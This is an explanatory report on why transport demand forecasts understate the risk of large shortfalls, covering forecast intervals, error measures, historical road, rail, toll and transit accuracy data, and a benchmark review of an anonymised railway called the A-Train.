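# Why project demand forecasts understate the risk of large shortfalls

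## What does an interval around a demand forecast claim?

A demand forecast for a transport project estimates how many passengers or vehicles will use it. Engineers use the forecast to decide how many tracks or lanes to build, and investors use it to judge whether fares or tolls will repay their money. Forecasters have traditionally supplied a single figure, called a point forecast. A forecast interval adds a range around that figure and the probability that actual demand will fall inside the range.

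### A number, a range and a distribution

Suppose a railway is forecast to carry 10 million passengers a year. A reader can't tell from this number alone whether demand is as likely to end up above 10 million as below. The forecaster might think three outcomes equally likely: 6 million, 9 million and 15 million. Their mean is 10 million, and their median, the middle value, is 9 million. A forecaster who reports the mean will publish "10 million" even though demand has a two-in-three chance of falling below it. According to *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), the choice depends on how the forecaster expects to be judged. The mean is the best answer if the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the median is best if it grows in proportion to the error. Readers commonly assume that a forecast is a mean, according to *Interpretation of point forecasts with unkown directive*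 (2015), but they can't confirm this from the number alone.

Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management*, reduces the forecaster's job to two questions: what value to expect, and how likely the outcome is to be, say, 5, 10 or 50 percent away from that value. A point forecast answers the first question at best, so it contains no information about risk.

"10 million, plus or minus 10 percent" is an incomplete answer to the second question, because it gives a range of 9 to 11 million but the reader does not know how often demand should fall inside it. Chatfield's *Prediction Intervals* (1998) defines an interval forecast as an upper and a lower limit with a prescribed probability attached. The National Academies' *Traffic Forecasting Accuracy Assessment Research* (2020), a US guide to road forecasting, gives the example of an agency that forecasts 40,000 vehicles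 a day. Judging by the agency's past accuracy, 60 percent of outcomes would lie between 32,000 and 44,000, and 90 percent between 25,000 and 60,000. Both ranges describe the same uncertainty, but a reader who saw only the first, without its 60 percent, might well take it for the full extent of the risk.

An interval for one year applies only to that year. If a forecaster gives a separate 95 percent interval for each of ten years, the chance that demand falls outside at least one of them is usually higher than 5 percent. Chatfield makes the same point about monthly sales.

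A full distribution assigns a probability to every possible level of demand. Gneiting and Katzfuss, in *Probabilistic forecasting*, reserve the term "probabilistic forecast" for this form. A lender who needs 7 million passengers to recover a loan can use the distribution to find the chance of getting fewer. The lender can also find percentiles. Demand has a 5 percent chance of falling below the 5th percentile and a 5 percent chance of exceeding the 95th, so the two percentiles form a 90 percent interval.

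### How to measure a forecast's error

The basic measure of error is the actual-to-forecast ratio, actual demand divided by forecast demand. If 6 million passengers use the invented railway, the ratio is 0.60. The shortfall is one minus the ratio, which here is 40 percent of the forecast.

Some studies divide by actual demand instead, and this makes the same error look much larger. If 5 million passengers appear where the forecast promised 10 million, demand is 50 percent below forecast, but the forecast is 100 percent above demand. The conversion is:

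overestimate = shortfall ÷ (1 − shortfall)

A shortfall of 30 percent of the forecast is an overestimate of 43 percent of actual demand, and a shortfall of 75 percent is an overestimate of 300 percent. Flyvbjerg reports both measures for one group of railways, where demand averaged 51.4 percent below forecast, an overestimate of 106 percent. The 106 percent is converted from the average shortfall, and averaging the projects' separate overestimates would generally give a higher figure. For example, two railways with actual demand at 25 and 75 percent of forecast have an average shortfall of 50 percent, which converts to an overestimate of 100 percent, but their individual overestimates of 300 and 33 percent average 167 percent. The National Academies prefer to divide by the forecast because nobody knows actual demand until the project opens. Shortfalls in the rest of this report are also percentages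 of the forecast.

For a group of projects, the two properties of the errors that matter are bias and spread. Suppose five completed railways have ratios of 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.10. Their mean is 0.80, so actual demand was on average 20 percent below forecast. This average error is the bias. The spread is how widely the ratios scatter around their mean. The average squared distance from the mean is the variance, which here is 0.04. The usual measure of spread is its square root, the standard deviation, which here is 0.20, or 20 percent of the forecast.

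Some popular measures mix bias and spread. The mean absolute error ignores the direction of each error, so it is 20 percent if every forecast is 20 percent too high, and also if half are 20 percent too high and half are 20 percent too low, even though the first set has only bias and the second has only spread. The National Academies recommend that agencies publish this measure only alongside the mean error and the 5th and 95th percentiles.

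Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If the forecasters of the five railways had each given a 90 percent interval of plus or minus 15 percent, only the ratios of 0.90 and 1.10 would have fallen inside, for a coverage of 40 percent. A forecaster can raise coverage by making every interval very wide, so Gneiting and Katzfuss aim for the narrowest distribution whose probabilities still match what happens.

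### From an interval to the chance of a shortfall

An interval implies a probability for every size of shortfall if the reader knows the shape of the error distribution. Forecasters commonly assume that errors follow the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, centred on the forecast. In the standard formula that Chatfield describes, the interval is then the forecast plus or minus a multiple of the errors' standard deviation. The multiple is 1.645 for a 90 percent interval and 1.96 for a 95 percent one.

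To find the risk of a shortfall, a reader can work backwards. First, divide the half-width of the interval by the multiple. If "plus or minus 10 percent" is a 90 percent interval, the standard deviation is 10 ÷ 1.645, or about 6.1 percent of the forecast. Second, divide the shortfall of interest by the standard deviation, to see how far out in the tail it lies: a 30 percent shortfall is 4.9 standard deviations below the centre. Third, look up how much of the normal curve lies beyond that point. In symbols:

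P(shortfall of at least s) = Φ(−s/σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation as a share of the forecast, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the probability of a value at or below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. For the interval above, the probability is about one in 2.5 million. If the same printed range, "plus or minus 10 percent", were a 50 percent interval, σ would be 14.8 percent and the probability would be about one in 50.

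The table gives the chance of three shortfalls for three values of σ.

| Standard deviation (σ) | Shortfall of 10% or more | Shortfall of 30% or more | Shortfall of 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 0.1% | 0.00003% |
| 20% | 31% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 37% | 16% | 4.8% |

A 30 percent shortfall lies three standard deviations from the centre if σ is 10 percent, but only one if σ is 30 percent. Tripling σ therefore raises the probability of a shortfall that large more than a hundredfold, from about 0.1 percent to about 16 percent, while the chance of a 10 percent shortfall only roughly doubles. An interval that is too narrow may therefore represent the risk of small shortfalls tolerably well and still greatly understate the risk of large ones, which are the ones that endanger a project's finances.

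The formula's accuracy depends on how well its two assumptions hold. Chatfield advises forecasters to check for asymmetric errors and for heavy tails, meaning that extreme outcomes are more common than under a normal curve. A normal curve also gives some probability to negative demand. This hardly matters when σ is 30 percent, but at 50 percent the probability of fewer than zero passengers is about 2 percent. Percentiles taken directly from past errors avoid the problem. In the road example, the 5th percentile is 25,000 vehicles against a forecast of 40,000, so the agency can estimate a 5 percent chance of a shortfall of 37.5 percent or more without assuming any particular curve.

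### Wrong centre and wrong width

A forecast can mislead because its centre, its width, or both are wrong. Suppose the forecaster for the invented railway gives a centre of 10 million and a standard deviation of 1 million, which makes the 90 percent interval 8.4 to 11.6 million. The table compares this forecast with four possible true distributions, all normal.

| What is wrong | True average | True standard deviation | Chance of a shortfall of 30% or more | Chance of landing in the stated 90% interval |
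|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 million | 1 million | 0.1% | 90% |
| Width | 10 million | 3 million | 16% | 42% |
| Centre | 8 million | 1 million | 16% | 36% |
| Both | 8 million | 3 million | 37% | 34% |

The risk of a large shortfall here is 16 percent whether the interval has the wrong width or the wrong centre, so that risk alone is not enough to identify the fault. High outcomes distinguish the two faults, because the chance that demand beats the forecast by 10 percent or more is 37 percent if only the width is wrong and 0.1 percent if only the centre is wrong.

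A wrong centre and a wrong width need different corrections. If only the centre is wrong, the forecaster should lower it to 8 million and can keep the width. Widening the interval around 10 million would cover the low outcomes, but it would also cover high ones that almost never occur. If only the width is wrong, the forecaster should widen the interval, because lowering the centre to 8 million would introduce a bias. When both are wrong, it is easy to correct only one. A forecaster who lowers the centre to 8 million but keeps the old standard deviation would put the chance of fewer than 5 million passengers at 0.1 percent, when the true chance is 16 percent.

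### Why high and low scenarios are not an interval

Many forecasts come in high, central and low versions, but these labels don't specify probabilities. For example, California law requires forecasts at high, medium and low levels of patronage for the state's high-speed railway, according to the California High-Speed Rail Authority's *2026 Draft Business Plan* (2026). If the invented railway had scenarios of 8, 10 and 12 million, they would look much like an interval on a chart. The range from 8 to 12 million might have a 95 percent chance of containing the outcome, or a 30 percent chance, and without knowing which, nobody can calculate σ or the risk of a shortfall.

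The UK Department for Transport's *TAG Uncertainty Toolkit* (2026) lists among the drawbacks of scenarios that they provide no information about likelihood and are not evenly spaced around the most likely outcome. It also notes that scenarios let planners examine rare but damaging events without having to put a probability on them. Scenarios are therefore useful for testing whether a project would survive a particular future.

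Some scenario ranges can be mistaken for intervals. The Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M4 Forecasting and Uncertainty* (2025) sets high and low growth scenarios for roads by adding to or subtracting from the central forecast 4 percent of base-year demand times the square root of the number of years ahead, up to a ceiling of 24 percent. If a road carries 40,000 vehicles today and the central forecast for nine years' time is 50,000, the adjustment is 12 percent of 40,000, or 4,800, and the range runs from 45,200 to 54,800. The range widens with time as the standard deviation of a random walk does, but the guidance does not state the probability that demand will fall within it. The central forecast is not a mean either, because the department describes this "core" scenario as one possible outcome among many and leaves out policies that the government has not committed to, "even if they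 would appear likely".

Population projections are a common input to demand forecasts, and the actual population can fall below their "low" scenario. In April 2026 the Office for National Statistics projected a UK population of 72.4 million in 2049, with a low variant of 66.8 million and a high variant of 81.3 million. It warned users not to read the variants as limits, and its zero net migration variant is below the low variant, at 65.5 million.

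Sponsors and lenders often test a project against a downside case, a pessimistic outcome for demand or revenue. The case becomes a statement about risk once they attach a probability to it. If they say that demand has a 5 percent chance of being that low or lower, the downside case is a 5th percentile, which others can check. For example, the sponsors of the A-Train, an anonymised rail project, put a 5 percent risk on a shortfall of 15 percent or more.

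### What a stated probability can be checked against

One outcome cannot show that a stated probability was wrong. If the invented railway opens with 6 million passengers, its 90 percent interval may have been sound and the project unlucky. But luck is a poor explanation if five out of ten projects fall outside their 90 percent intervals. With sound intervals and unrelated errors, that many misses would occur in only about one in 600 groups of ten.

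Checking a forecast therefore requires a reference class, a set of completed, comparable projects whose forecast errors are known. Judging a new project by that record is called taking the outside view. The inside view, which Flyvbjerg calls the conventional and intuitive approach, uses the project's own details, such as its route, its fares and the population near its stations. Flyvbjerg takes the distinction from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Because the outside view uses both the average of past outcomes and their variation, it can show that an interval has the wrong centre as well as the wrong width. However, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues caution in *Reference class forecasting* that questions remain about the method's validity and about where it applies.

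## How far does actual demand fall from the forecast?

Few completed projects have both a forecast and an outcome on record, and before 2005 most studies covered only a handful. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, assembled the first sample large enough for statistical tests. It covers 27 railways and 183 roads in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998 at a total cost of about $59 billion. For each project, they compared actual traffic in the first year of operation with the first-year forecast that decision-makers had when they approved construction.

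### Railways and roads in the first large sample

Demand on most of the railways fell far short of the forecast. Excluding two outliers, the mean ratio of actual to forecast demand was 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Of the 25 railways left, 84 percent fell more than 20 percent short, 72 percent more than 40 percent short, and 40 percent more than 60 percent short. None exceeded its forecast by more than 20 percent.

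The two outliers are German lines in Karlsruhe. The published averages imply that they carried about twice as many passengers as forecast. Including them raises the mean ratio to 0.61 and almost doubles the standard deviation, to 0.52, but the share of railways that fell more than 40 percent short drops only from 72 to 67 percent. Much of the standard deviation therefore comes from two lines that exceeded their forecasts, so it can mislead readers about the risk of a shortfall.

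Roads carried 9.5 percent more traffic than forecast on average, but the standard deviation was 44 percent. Traffic differed from the forecast by more than 20 percent on half of the roads, and by more than 40 percent on a quarter. The average was small because the errors largely cancelled out. Traffic was more than 20 percent below forecast on 21 percent of the roads and more than 20 percent above it on 28 percent. Someone who knew only the average would not suspect that a new road had a one-in-five chance of a shortfall of more than 20 percent.

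The normal curve fits the railways better than the roads. For the 25 railways, a curve with the observed mean and standard deviation predicts that 66 percent would fall more than 40 percent short, fairly close to the actual 72 percent. For the roads, it predicts that 66 percent would miss by more than 20 percent, but only 50 percent did. A minority of roads with far more traffic than forecast probably increased the standard deviation. Some of these were in Denmark, where forecasters had adjusted their models to the fall in traffic after the oil crises of the 1970s and kept those assumptions when traffic recovered. As a result, the average error of Danish road forecasts grew from 3 to 55 percent in about a decade.

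Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no sign that either kind of forecast had become more accurate over the 30 years. Flyvbjerg later enlarged the rail sample to 62 projects, which became the benchmark for the A-Train.

### Roads in later data

The National Academies' 2020 guide uses the largest collection of road forecasts, covering 1,291 completed projects in the United States and Europe. Traffic averaged 5.6 percent below forecast, and the median project was 7.5 percent below. About one road in twenty fell short of its forecast by 38 percent or more, and about one in twenty exceeded it by 37 percent or more. As in the 2005 sample, the spread was many times larger than the bias, but these forecasts were slightly too high on average, while the 2005 forecasts were too low.

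Forecast errors seem to have shrunk. Traffic on projects that opened in the 1990s differed from the forecast by 28 percent on average, ignoring direction, compared with 17 percent for the whole database. Better models may explain some of this, but the National Academies suggest that forecasting may also have become easier. States now build fewer big projects, and most records of routine jobs such as repaving are recent. Traffic is easier to predict on an existing road due for repaving than on a motorway that hasn't been built. The 17 percent average is therefore a poor guide to the forecasting risk for a large new road.

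The spread can be narrower for some groups of roads. In a presentation on 55 toll-free roads in the United Kingdom, published by the Australian transport research bureau BITRE (2019), 90 percent of the observed traffic was within 27.5 percent of the forecast. The forecasts were five years old on average. In the National Academies' data, the average miss was 12 percent on road segments with at least 60,000 vehicles a day and 25 percent on all segments. The average miss also varied by agency, from about 14 percent for the most accurate agency to 32 percent for the least accurate.

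The range of errors also depends on whether the evaluator compares forecasts by project or by segment. A road project often consists of several segments, each with its own forecast. In the US and European data, traffic on 90 percent of segments was between 45 percent below and 66 percent above forecast. The range for whole projects was narrower, from 38 percent below to 37 percent above, because a segment with too little traffic can offset another with too much. The wider range is more relevant to an investor whose income depends on a single bridge.

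Two Korean studies show how much such choices may matter. Park and Kim, in *The accuracy of project-type traffic forecasts*, analysed 308 road and rail projects and found an average error of minus 46.6 percent. Demand fell short especially on railways, on expressways and national highways, and on projects run by local governments. Kim, Park and Kim (2024), in *Evaluation of Traffic Demand Forecasts for Road Projects in Korea*, found traffic 11.6 percent above forecast on average, with no statistically significant bias. They studied 62 road projects and included traffic on the surrounding roads, for a total of 690 sections. Their sample had no railways, and all its projects had gone through a type of feasibility study that Park and Kim associate with less bias in road forecasts. Any of these choices could explain the difference between the two averages.

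In two of the National Academies' case studies, traffic fell further below forecast on the new part of a project than on the existing part, where forecasters could start from current traffic. On Eastown Road in Ohio, traffic was 20 percent below forecast on the existing road and 43 percent below on the extension. On Boston's Central Artery, it was 4 percent below on the modified links and 16 percent below on the new ones. Two cases can't establish a rule, but in both, an average over all the links would have hidden the larger shortfall.

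### Toll roads

Toll-road forecasts tend to be too high, and their errors vary widely. Between 2002 and 2005, Robert Bain and colleagues at the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's built a database of 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels around the world. According to a review by BITRE (2019), actual traffic in the first year averaged 0.77 of the forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Forecasts were less reliable for trucks, which usually pay higher tolls, than for cars. The standard deviation for trucks was 0.33. Overestimates were more common in countries that had never had toll roads before.

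If the ratios followed a normal curve, about 39 percent of toll roads would have a shortfall of at least 30 percent, and 15 percent would have one of at least 50 percent. If a lender corrected for the bias by cutting every forecast by 23 percent, the average error would disappear, but the standard deviation would be 0.26 ÷ 0.77, or 34 percent of the lowered forecast. Traffic would still have about a 19 percent chance of falling at least 30 percent below the lowered forecast.

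Standard & Poor's *Traffic forecasting risk study update 2004* compared 87 toll roads with the 183 roads in Flyvbjerg's sample, more than 90 percent of which were toll-free. After adjusting for the optimism of the toll-road forecasts, it found little difference in accuracy between the two groups. This suggests that tolls are associated more with lower typical traffic relative to forecast than with a wider spread of results. The published standard deviation was 26 percent for the toll roads and 44 percent for Flyvbjerg's sample, although a few very busy roads probably inflate the 44 percent figure.

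National samples of toll roads are small. First-year traffic on five Australian toll roads averaged 45 percent below forecast, but BITRE notes that with so few roads it is unclear whether Australia did worse than the rest of the world. For 14 Spanish toll roads, the average overestimate was about 35 percent. If that is a percentage of actual traffic, the shortfall was about 26 percent of the forecast, close to the international average.

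### US transit: a smaller bias and a persistent spread

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are public transit investments based on accurate forecasts?*, analysed 164 large public transport projects in the United States, including railways, tramways and bus rapid transit. Ridership was 24.6 percent below forecast on average, and about 70 percent of the projects fell short.

*Accuracy and Uncertainty in Traffic and Transit Ridership Forecasts* (Hoque, 2022), an earlier dissertation based on the same database, reports the spread for the 136 projects with a passenger count from within two years of opening. The median project fell 31 percent short of its forecast, and the standard deviation of the differences from forecast was 46 percent. The 95th percentile was 45 percent above forecast and the 5th was 82 percent below, so one project in twenty attracted less than a fifth of the passengers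 forecast.

A type of transit can have a small average shortfall and still have a wide spread of outcomes. On 15 heavy-rail projects (metros and similar lines), ridership averaged 48 percent below forecast, and 90 percent of outcomes were between 72 and 19 percent below. On 18 streetcar projects, ridership averaged only 15 percent below forecast, but the same share of outcomes ranged from 87 percent below to 58 percent above. Heavy-rail forecasts mainly needed to be lower, while streetcar forecasts needed a much wider interval. The worst streetcar projects fell further below forecast than the worst heavy-rail projects, but with so few projects, each 5th percentile depends on one or two cases.

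Hoque and colleagues report that ridership averaged about 52 percent below forecast for forecasts made before 2000 and about 22 percent below for those made since. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the dissertation gives almost the same two figures for projects grouped by opening year. When it groups them by forecast date, the shortfall for forecasts made before 2000 is 42 percent. The table shows the breakdown by forecast date but omits the 12 most recent forecasts, which are too few to divide further.

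| Forecast made | Projects | Average error | Range of 90% of outcomes | Average miss, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 39 | −42% | −81% to +11% | 46% |
| 2000 to 2008 | 30 | −19% | −66% to +41% | 31% |
| 2008 to 2012 | 22 | −25% | −83% to +44% | 45% |

The average shortfall roughly halved after 2000, but the range widened because more projects beat their forecasts while others still fell far short. Forecasts from 2008 to 2012 missed by almost as much as those from before 2000, and the 5th percentile was about the same. These figures give lenders little reason to think that the risk of a very large shortfall fell along with the average.

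Hoque and colleagues link the improvement to tools that the Federal Transit Administration introduced with its main grant programme for new lines. The programme also requires agencies to compare forecasts with outcomes after a line opens. They report that the average shortfall for projects with these grants fell from 43 percent for forecasts made before 2001 to 17 percent for later ones. But the average shortfall for projects without the grants also fell, from 39 to 20 percent, so federal review probably doesn't explain all of the improvement unless its methods spread to other projects.

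Interviews with 13 transit professionals support a different account of how the federal rules helped. According to Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit*, the federal government adopted a new measure of project benefits that gave less weight to the ridership forecast. The measure explained benefits to the public poorly, but it unexpectedly made ridership forecasts more reliable. Voulgaris (2020), in *What Is a Forecast for?*, argues that users need to understand forecasters' motives to judge which new forecasts to trust.

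Forecast accuracy also depends on factors that have little to do with forecasting skill. Projects whose ridership Hoque measured between 2008 and 2012, when transit use was rising even as agencies cut services, had an average shortfall of only 15 percent. From 2012 to 2018, bus ridership fell by almost 15 percent and rail ridership by about 4 percent across US metropolitan areas, and the forecasts stopped improving. *Trust in forecasts?*, a study of 67 federally supported projects completed between 1983 and 2012, found that accuracy was related to construction time, but not to planning time or the city's earlier experience with that type of transit.

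The US results do not show that rail forecasts in general have improved since the 2005 sample. Hoque's database includes 32 bus rapid transit projects, whose ridership averaged only 8 percent below forecast, and Flyvbjerg's rail sample had none. The two studies also differ in how they chose forecasts and counts.

### The databases side by side

Negative numbers in the table mean that demand was below forecast. Blank cells are figures that the sources do not report.

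| Projects | Source | Number | Average error | Standard deviation | Range of 90% of outcomes | Large shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, without two outliers | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 25 | −51.4% | 28% | | 72% fell more than 40% short |
| Railways, with the outliers | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 27 | −39.5% | 52% | | 67% fell more than 40% short |
| Roads, 14-country sample | Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 183 | +9.5% | 44% | | 21% fell more than 20% short |
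| Roads, US and Europe | National Academies | 1,291 | −5.6% | | −38% to +37% | 5% fell at least 38% short |
| Toll-free roads, UK | BITRE | 55 | | | −27.5% to +27.5% | |
| Toll roads, worldwide | BITRE | 104 | −23% | 26% | | |
| Transit, US | Hoque | 136 | −24.7% | 46% | −82% to +45% | 50% fell at least 31% short |
| Roads and railways, Korea | Park and Kim | 308 | −46.6% | | | |
| Roads and their surroundings, Korea | Kim and colleagues | 62 | +11.6% | | | |

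Toll roads and US transit have nearly the same average forecast error, but the standard deviation for transit is almost twice as large. A sponsor who borrowed only the average from one group would badly misjudge how widely errors vary in the other, even though the average would be about right.

### First-year demand and ramp-up

Most of these figures come from the first year or two of operation, which sponsors often say is too early. Travellers need time to discover a new line and change their habits, and the operator may have early operating problems. A forecaster might therefore allow for a period of growth, called the ramp-up, with 50 percent of full demand in the first year and 80 percent in the second. Comparing first-year traffic with the forecast of full demand makes the shortfall look too large. Comparing it with a first-year forecast that allows for ramp-up is fair, but the result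 combines errors in the level of full demand and in the speed of growth.

In *Measuring Inaccuracy in Travel Demand Forecasting*, Flyvbjerg (2005) accepts that a later year, such as the fifth, would in principle be better than the first for comparing demand with the forecast. But few projects have both a forecast and a count for that later year, so a large study has to use the first. Flyvbjerg also argues that the choice makes little difference, because projects that start below forecast tend to stay there. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, Eurostar trains carried only 45 percent of the passengers forecast for the opening year. The Humber Bridge in England had about half its forecast traffic after 16 years. In Baltimore, Buffalo and Pittsburgh, ridership on new urban railways fell over time.

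Shortfalls also persist on average, though they are smaller than in these cases, which a critic could say Flyvbjerg picked because they are striking. For the Standard & Poor's toll roads, the mean ratio of actual to forecast traffic stayed between 0.77 and 0.80 from the first year to the fifth. In Hoque's transit data, ridership was 25 percent below forecast within two years of opening and 20 percent below in the fifth year. That change was not statistically significant, and some of it may reflect which projects had counts, since the fifth-year figure comes from only 26 projects. The strongest evidence for ramp-up comes from Australia, where BITRE reports that errors in toll road forecasts shrank over time, although traffic on some roads was still 19 percent below forecast after six years.

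The A-Train's sponsors expected much faster growth. They assumed that demand would be 60 percent of the forecast in the first year and reach 100 percent in the fifth. Flyvbjerg compared this with 11 railways that had yearly data:

| Demand as a share of forecast | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors' plan for the A-Train | 60% | 75% | 85% | 95% | 100% |
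| Average of the 11 railways | 41% | 49% | 68% | 51% | 55% |

The sponsors planned for a gain of 40 percentage points, but the 11 railways gained 14. The average jumped to 68 percent in the third year and then dropped, which shows how noisy an average of 11 projects can be. Even the best year was well below the A-Train's plan for that year.

Early counts can also overstate lasting demand, because many people cross a new bridge just to see it. On the Øresund Bridge between Denmark and Sweden, road traffic in the first month was 19 percent higher than in the same month a year later. The averages suggest that first-year data overstate the lasting bias by a few percentage points at most, but they give no sign that the spread shrinks reliably as projects mature. In Hoque's data, the range containing 90 percent of outcomes was narrower for projects counted in their fifth year, but wider for those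 counted later.

### Which forecast counts

A large project usually has several forecasts, made at different stages of planning. Flyvbjerg uses the one that existed at the time of the decision, because only that forecast could have influenced it. Sponsors sometimes argue that early forecasts were provisional and that evaluators should use a later, better-informed one. But if the errors came merely from a lack of early information, some forecasts should be too high and others too low, and for railways the errors were overwhelmingly in one direction. When no forecast from the time of the decision survived, Flyvbjerg and colleagues used the closest one available, which was typically later and so probably more accurate.

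Hoque used the latest forecast on record, most often from the stage when the government decided on funding. If a count came from a later year than the forecast, Hoque extended the forecast to that year. Both studies made defensible choices, but Hoque's later forecasts and counts probably make the US projects look somewhat better than Flyvbjerg's rules would.

Converting a forecast from one year to another can introduce errors. The South Bay Expressway, a privately financed toll road in San Diego, opened in November 2007, just before the recession. According to the National Academies, its long-term forecasts were reasonably accurate, but the early-year estimates, made by drawing a straight line back from them, were far too high. The owner raised tolls to make up for the low traffic, which reduced demand further, and went bankrupt in 2010. An evaluator would rate the forecast good or bad depending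 on the year they checked, but the lenders needed the early years to be accurate.

### Projects missing from the data

None of the databases is a random sample. Flyvbjerg and colleagues considered 485 projects and rejected 275 of them. They rejected 151 because earlier researchers had used adjusted traffic figures instead of original counts, and the other 124 because those researchers had measured the error in an incompatible way. Hoque's 164 transit projects are a little under 60 percent of the roughly 283 built in the United States between 1974 and 2019.

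Flyvbjerg expects projects missing from the data to have larger shortfalls than those on record, which would mean the published figures understate the problem. Private owners often keep traffic data secret from competitors, and both public and private owners have a reason to withhold figures that would embarrass them. His expectation is plausible, but nobody can test it without the missing data.

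Gaps in the data can also distort results in the other direction. Hoque's breakdown by forecast date has no date for 33 of the 136 projects. Ridership averaged 29 percent below forecast on the dated projects and 25 percent below on all 136, which implies that the undated projects were only about 11 percent below. Any trend calculated from the dated projects therefore leaves out a quarter of the sample. The improvement since 2000 would be smaller than it appears if most of the undated forecasts were old, and larger if most were recent.

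### Recessions and the pandemic

An economic shock can push many projects below forecast at once. The National Academies estimate that each extra percentage point of unemployment in the opening year lowers median traffic by 3 percent. A road that opens at 9.5 percent unemployment would therefore have about 15 percent less traffic than one with the same forecast that opens at 4.5 percent. Hoque calculates that without the high unemployment of 2008 to 2014, traffic in the road database would have averaged 1 percent above forecast instead of 6 percent below.

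Projects from the same years share shocks such as recessions, so their forecast errors are not independent. A hundred roads that opened during one recession are weaker evidence of the risk to a future road than a hundred that opened over several decades.

Shared shocks explain much less of the spread in outcomes than of the average shortfall. Hoque adjusted the results of transit projects that opened from 2012 onwards for changes in population, income, petrol prices and competition from ride-hailing services such as Uber. The average shortfall fell from 19 to 9 percent, but 90 percent of outcomes still lay between 75 percent below and 69 percent above forecast. Some of the change may come from the smaller sample, since only 52 of the 65 projects had enough data for the adjustment.

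The databases contain little or no evidence from the pandemic. The toll-road data date from 2005 or earlier, the National Academies published their road results in 2020, and Hoque's transit projects opened between the 1970s and the 2010s. Future studies will have to decide how to treat projects such as a railway that opened in 2018 and had its second-year count in 2020, when transit use collapsed. Including many of them would make the average shortfall reflect one extraordinary event, but excluding them all would understate the risk to lenders, who are owed repayment even in bad years.

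## How is a forecast's risk of shortfall compared with the historical record?

The A-Train, the anonymised project in Flyvbjerg's case study, is a planned railway costing several billion dollars. A government sponsored it as a public-private partnership in which a private company would build and run the line. The sponsors asked an investor for hundreds of millions of dollars. The investor would also bear a substantial part of the demand risk, losing money if too few passengers used the railway. Before deciding, the investor commissioned a review of the demand forecast.

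The review had eight steps:

1. Describe the forecast.
2. Build a benchmark from completed projects.
3. Compare the forecast with the benchmark.
4. Check how accurate the forecaster's earlier forecasts were.
5. Look for further risks specific to the project.
6. Estimate the expected outcome.
7. Ask the forecaster to comment.
8. Conclude whether the forecast is too high or too low, and by how much.

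### The forecast and its downside case

The sponsors forecast 14.1 million passengers in the first year, rising to 17.7 million ten years later. They thought demand was as likely to be above the forecast as below it.

The sponsors also gave a downside case, in which demand and revenue were 15 percent lower, with 12.0 million passengers in the first year. They were 95 percent confident of doing better, so they put the risk of a shortfall of 15 percent or more at 5 percent. If errors follow a normal curve, this implies a standard deviation of 15 ÷ 1.645, or 9.1 percent of the forecast.

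The forecaster, a large international consultancy, based the downside case on its experience of Monte Carlo simulations for other projects. These simulations run a model many times with randomly varied inputs, such as fares or population growth, and record how much the results vary. The 9.1 percent therefore reflected the spread of results from earlier models, which can differ greatly from how far earlier forecasts were from actual demand.

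### The benchmark of 61 railways

For the benchmark, Flyvbjerg enlarged the 2005 sample from 210 to 475 transport projects, including 62 railways with technology and regulation comparable to the A-Train's. He chose typical forecasts as the benchmark rather than the best possible forecast, because the best possible forecast has no error and so would not show the investor how often forecasters are wrong or by how much.

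Forecasts were too high for 53 of the 62 railways. Those 53 carried, on average, half the passengers forecast. The table gives the ratio of actual to forecast demand in the first year, with and without one outlier.

| Actual-to-forecast ratio | All 62 railways | 61 railways, without the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Standard deviation | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Lower quartile | 0.36 | 0.35 |
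| Median | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Upper quartile | 0.79 | 0.78 |

Flyvbjerg left the outlier, a railway, out of the main comparison because it might be a measurement error. Judging by the published means and standard deviations, it carried roughly two and a half to three times as many passengers as forecast. Flyvbjerg does not name the railway, but it could be the Karlsruhe–Bretten light-rail line in Germany, where demand was 158 percent above forecast (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021, *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*). Excluding the outlier cuts the standard deviation by a fifth but barely changes the quartiles.

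Other samples from the same database give broadly similar results. *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls in Urban Rail and Other Infrastructure* (2013) reports that demand was at least 70 percent below forecast for a quarter of the original 27 railways, compared with at least 65 percent below for a quarter of the 61. Flyvbjerg and Bester later reported a mean ratio of 0.66 for 74 railways, slightly better than the 0.63 for all 62. These samples overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate databases would be.

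### What the benchmark implies in passengers

If the A-Train's forecast was as accurate as the average forecast in the benchmark, the train would carry 8.3 million passengers in its first year, 59 percent of the number forecast. Flyvbjerg used the benchmark's percentiles to calculate intervals for the A-Train. The table compares these intervals with those implied by the sponsors' standard deviation if errors are normally distributed.

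| First-year passengers | Sponsors' forecast | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Expected outcome | 14.1 million | 8.3 million |
| 50 percent interval | 13.2 to 15.0 million | 4.9 to 11.0 million |
| 80 percent interval | 12.5 to 15.7 million | 3.2 to 14.2 million |
| 90 percent interval | 12.0 to 16.2 million | 2.1 to 15.5 million |

The benchmark's 90 percent interval is about three times as wide as the sponsors' interval, and most of it lies below their downside case. The sponsors' point forecast is barely inside the benchmark's 80 percent interval.

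The sponsors' 90 percent interval runs from 0.85 to 1.15 times the forecast. An interval that narrow would have contained actual demand for only 15 to 20 percent of the 61 railways in the benchmark. The ratio of actual to forecast demand was below 0.85 for 80 percent of them and above 1.15 for at most 5 percent, since the 95th percentile was 1.10.

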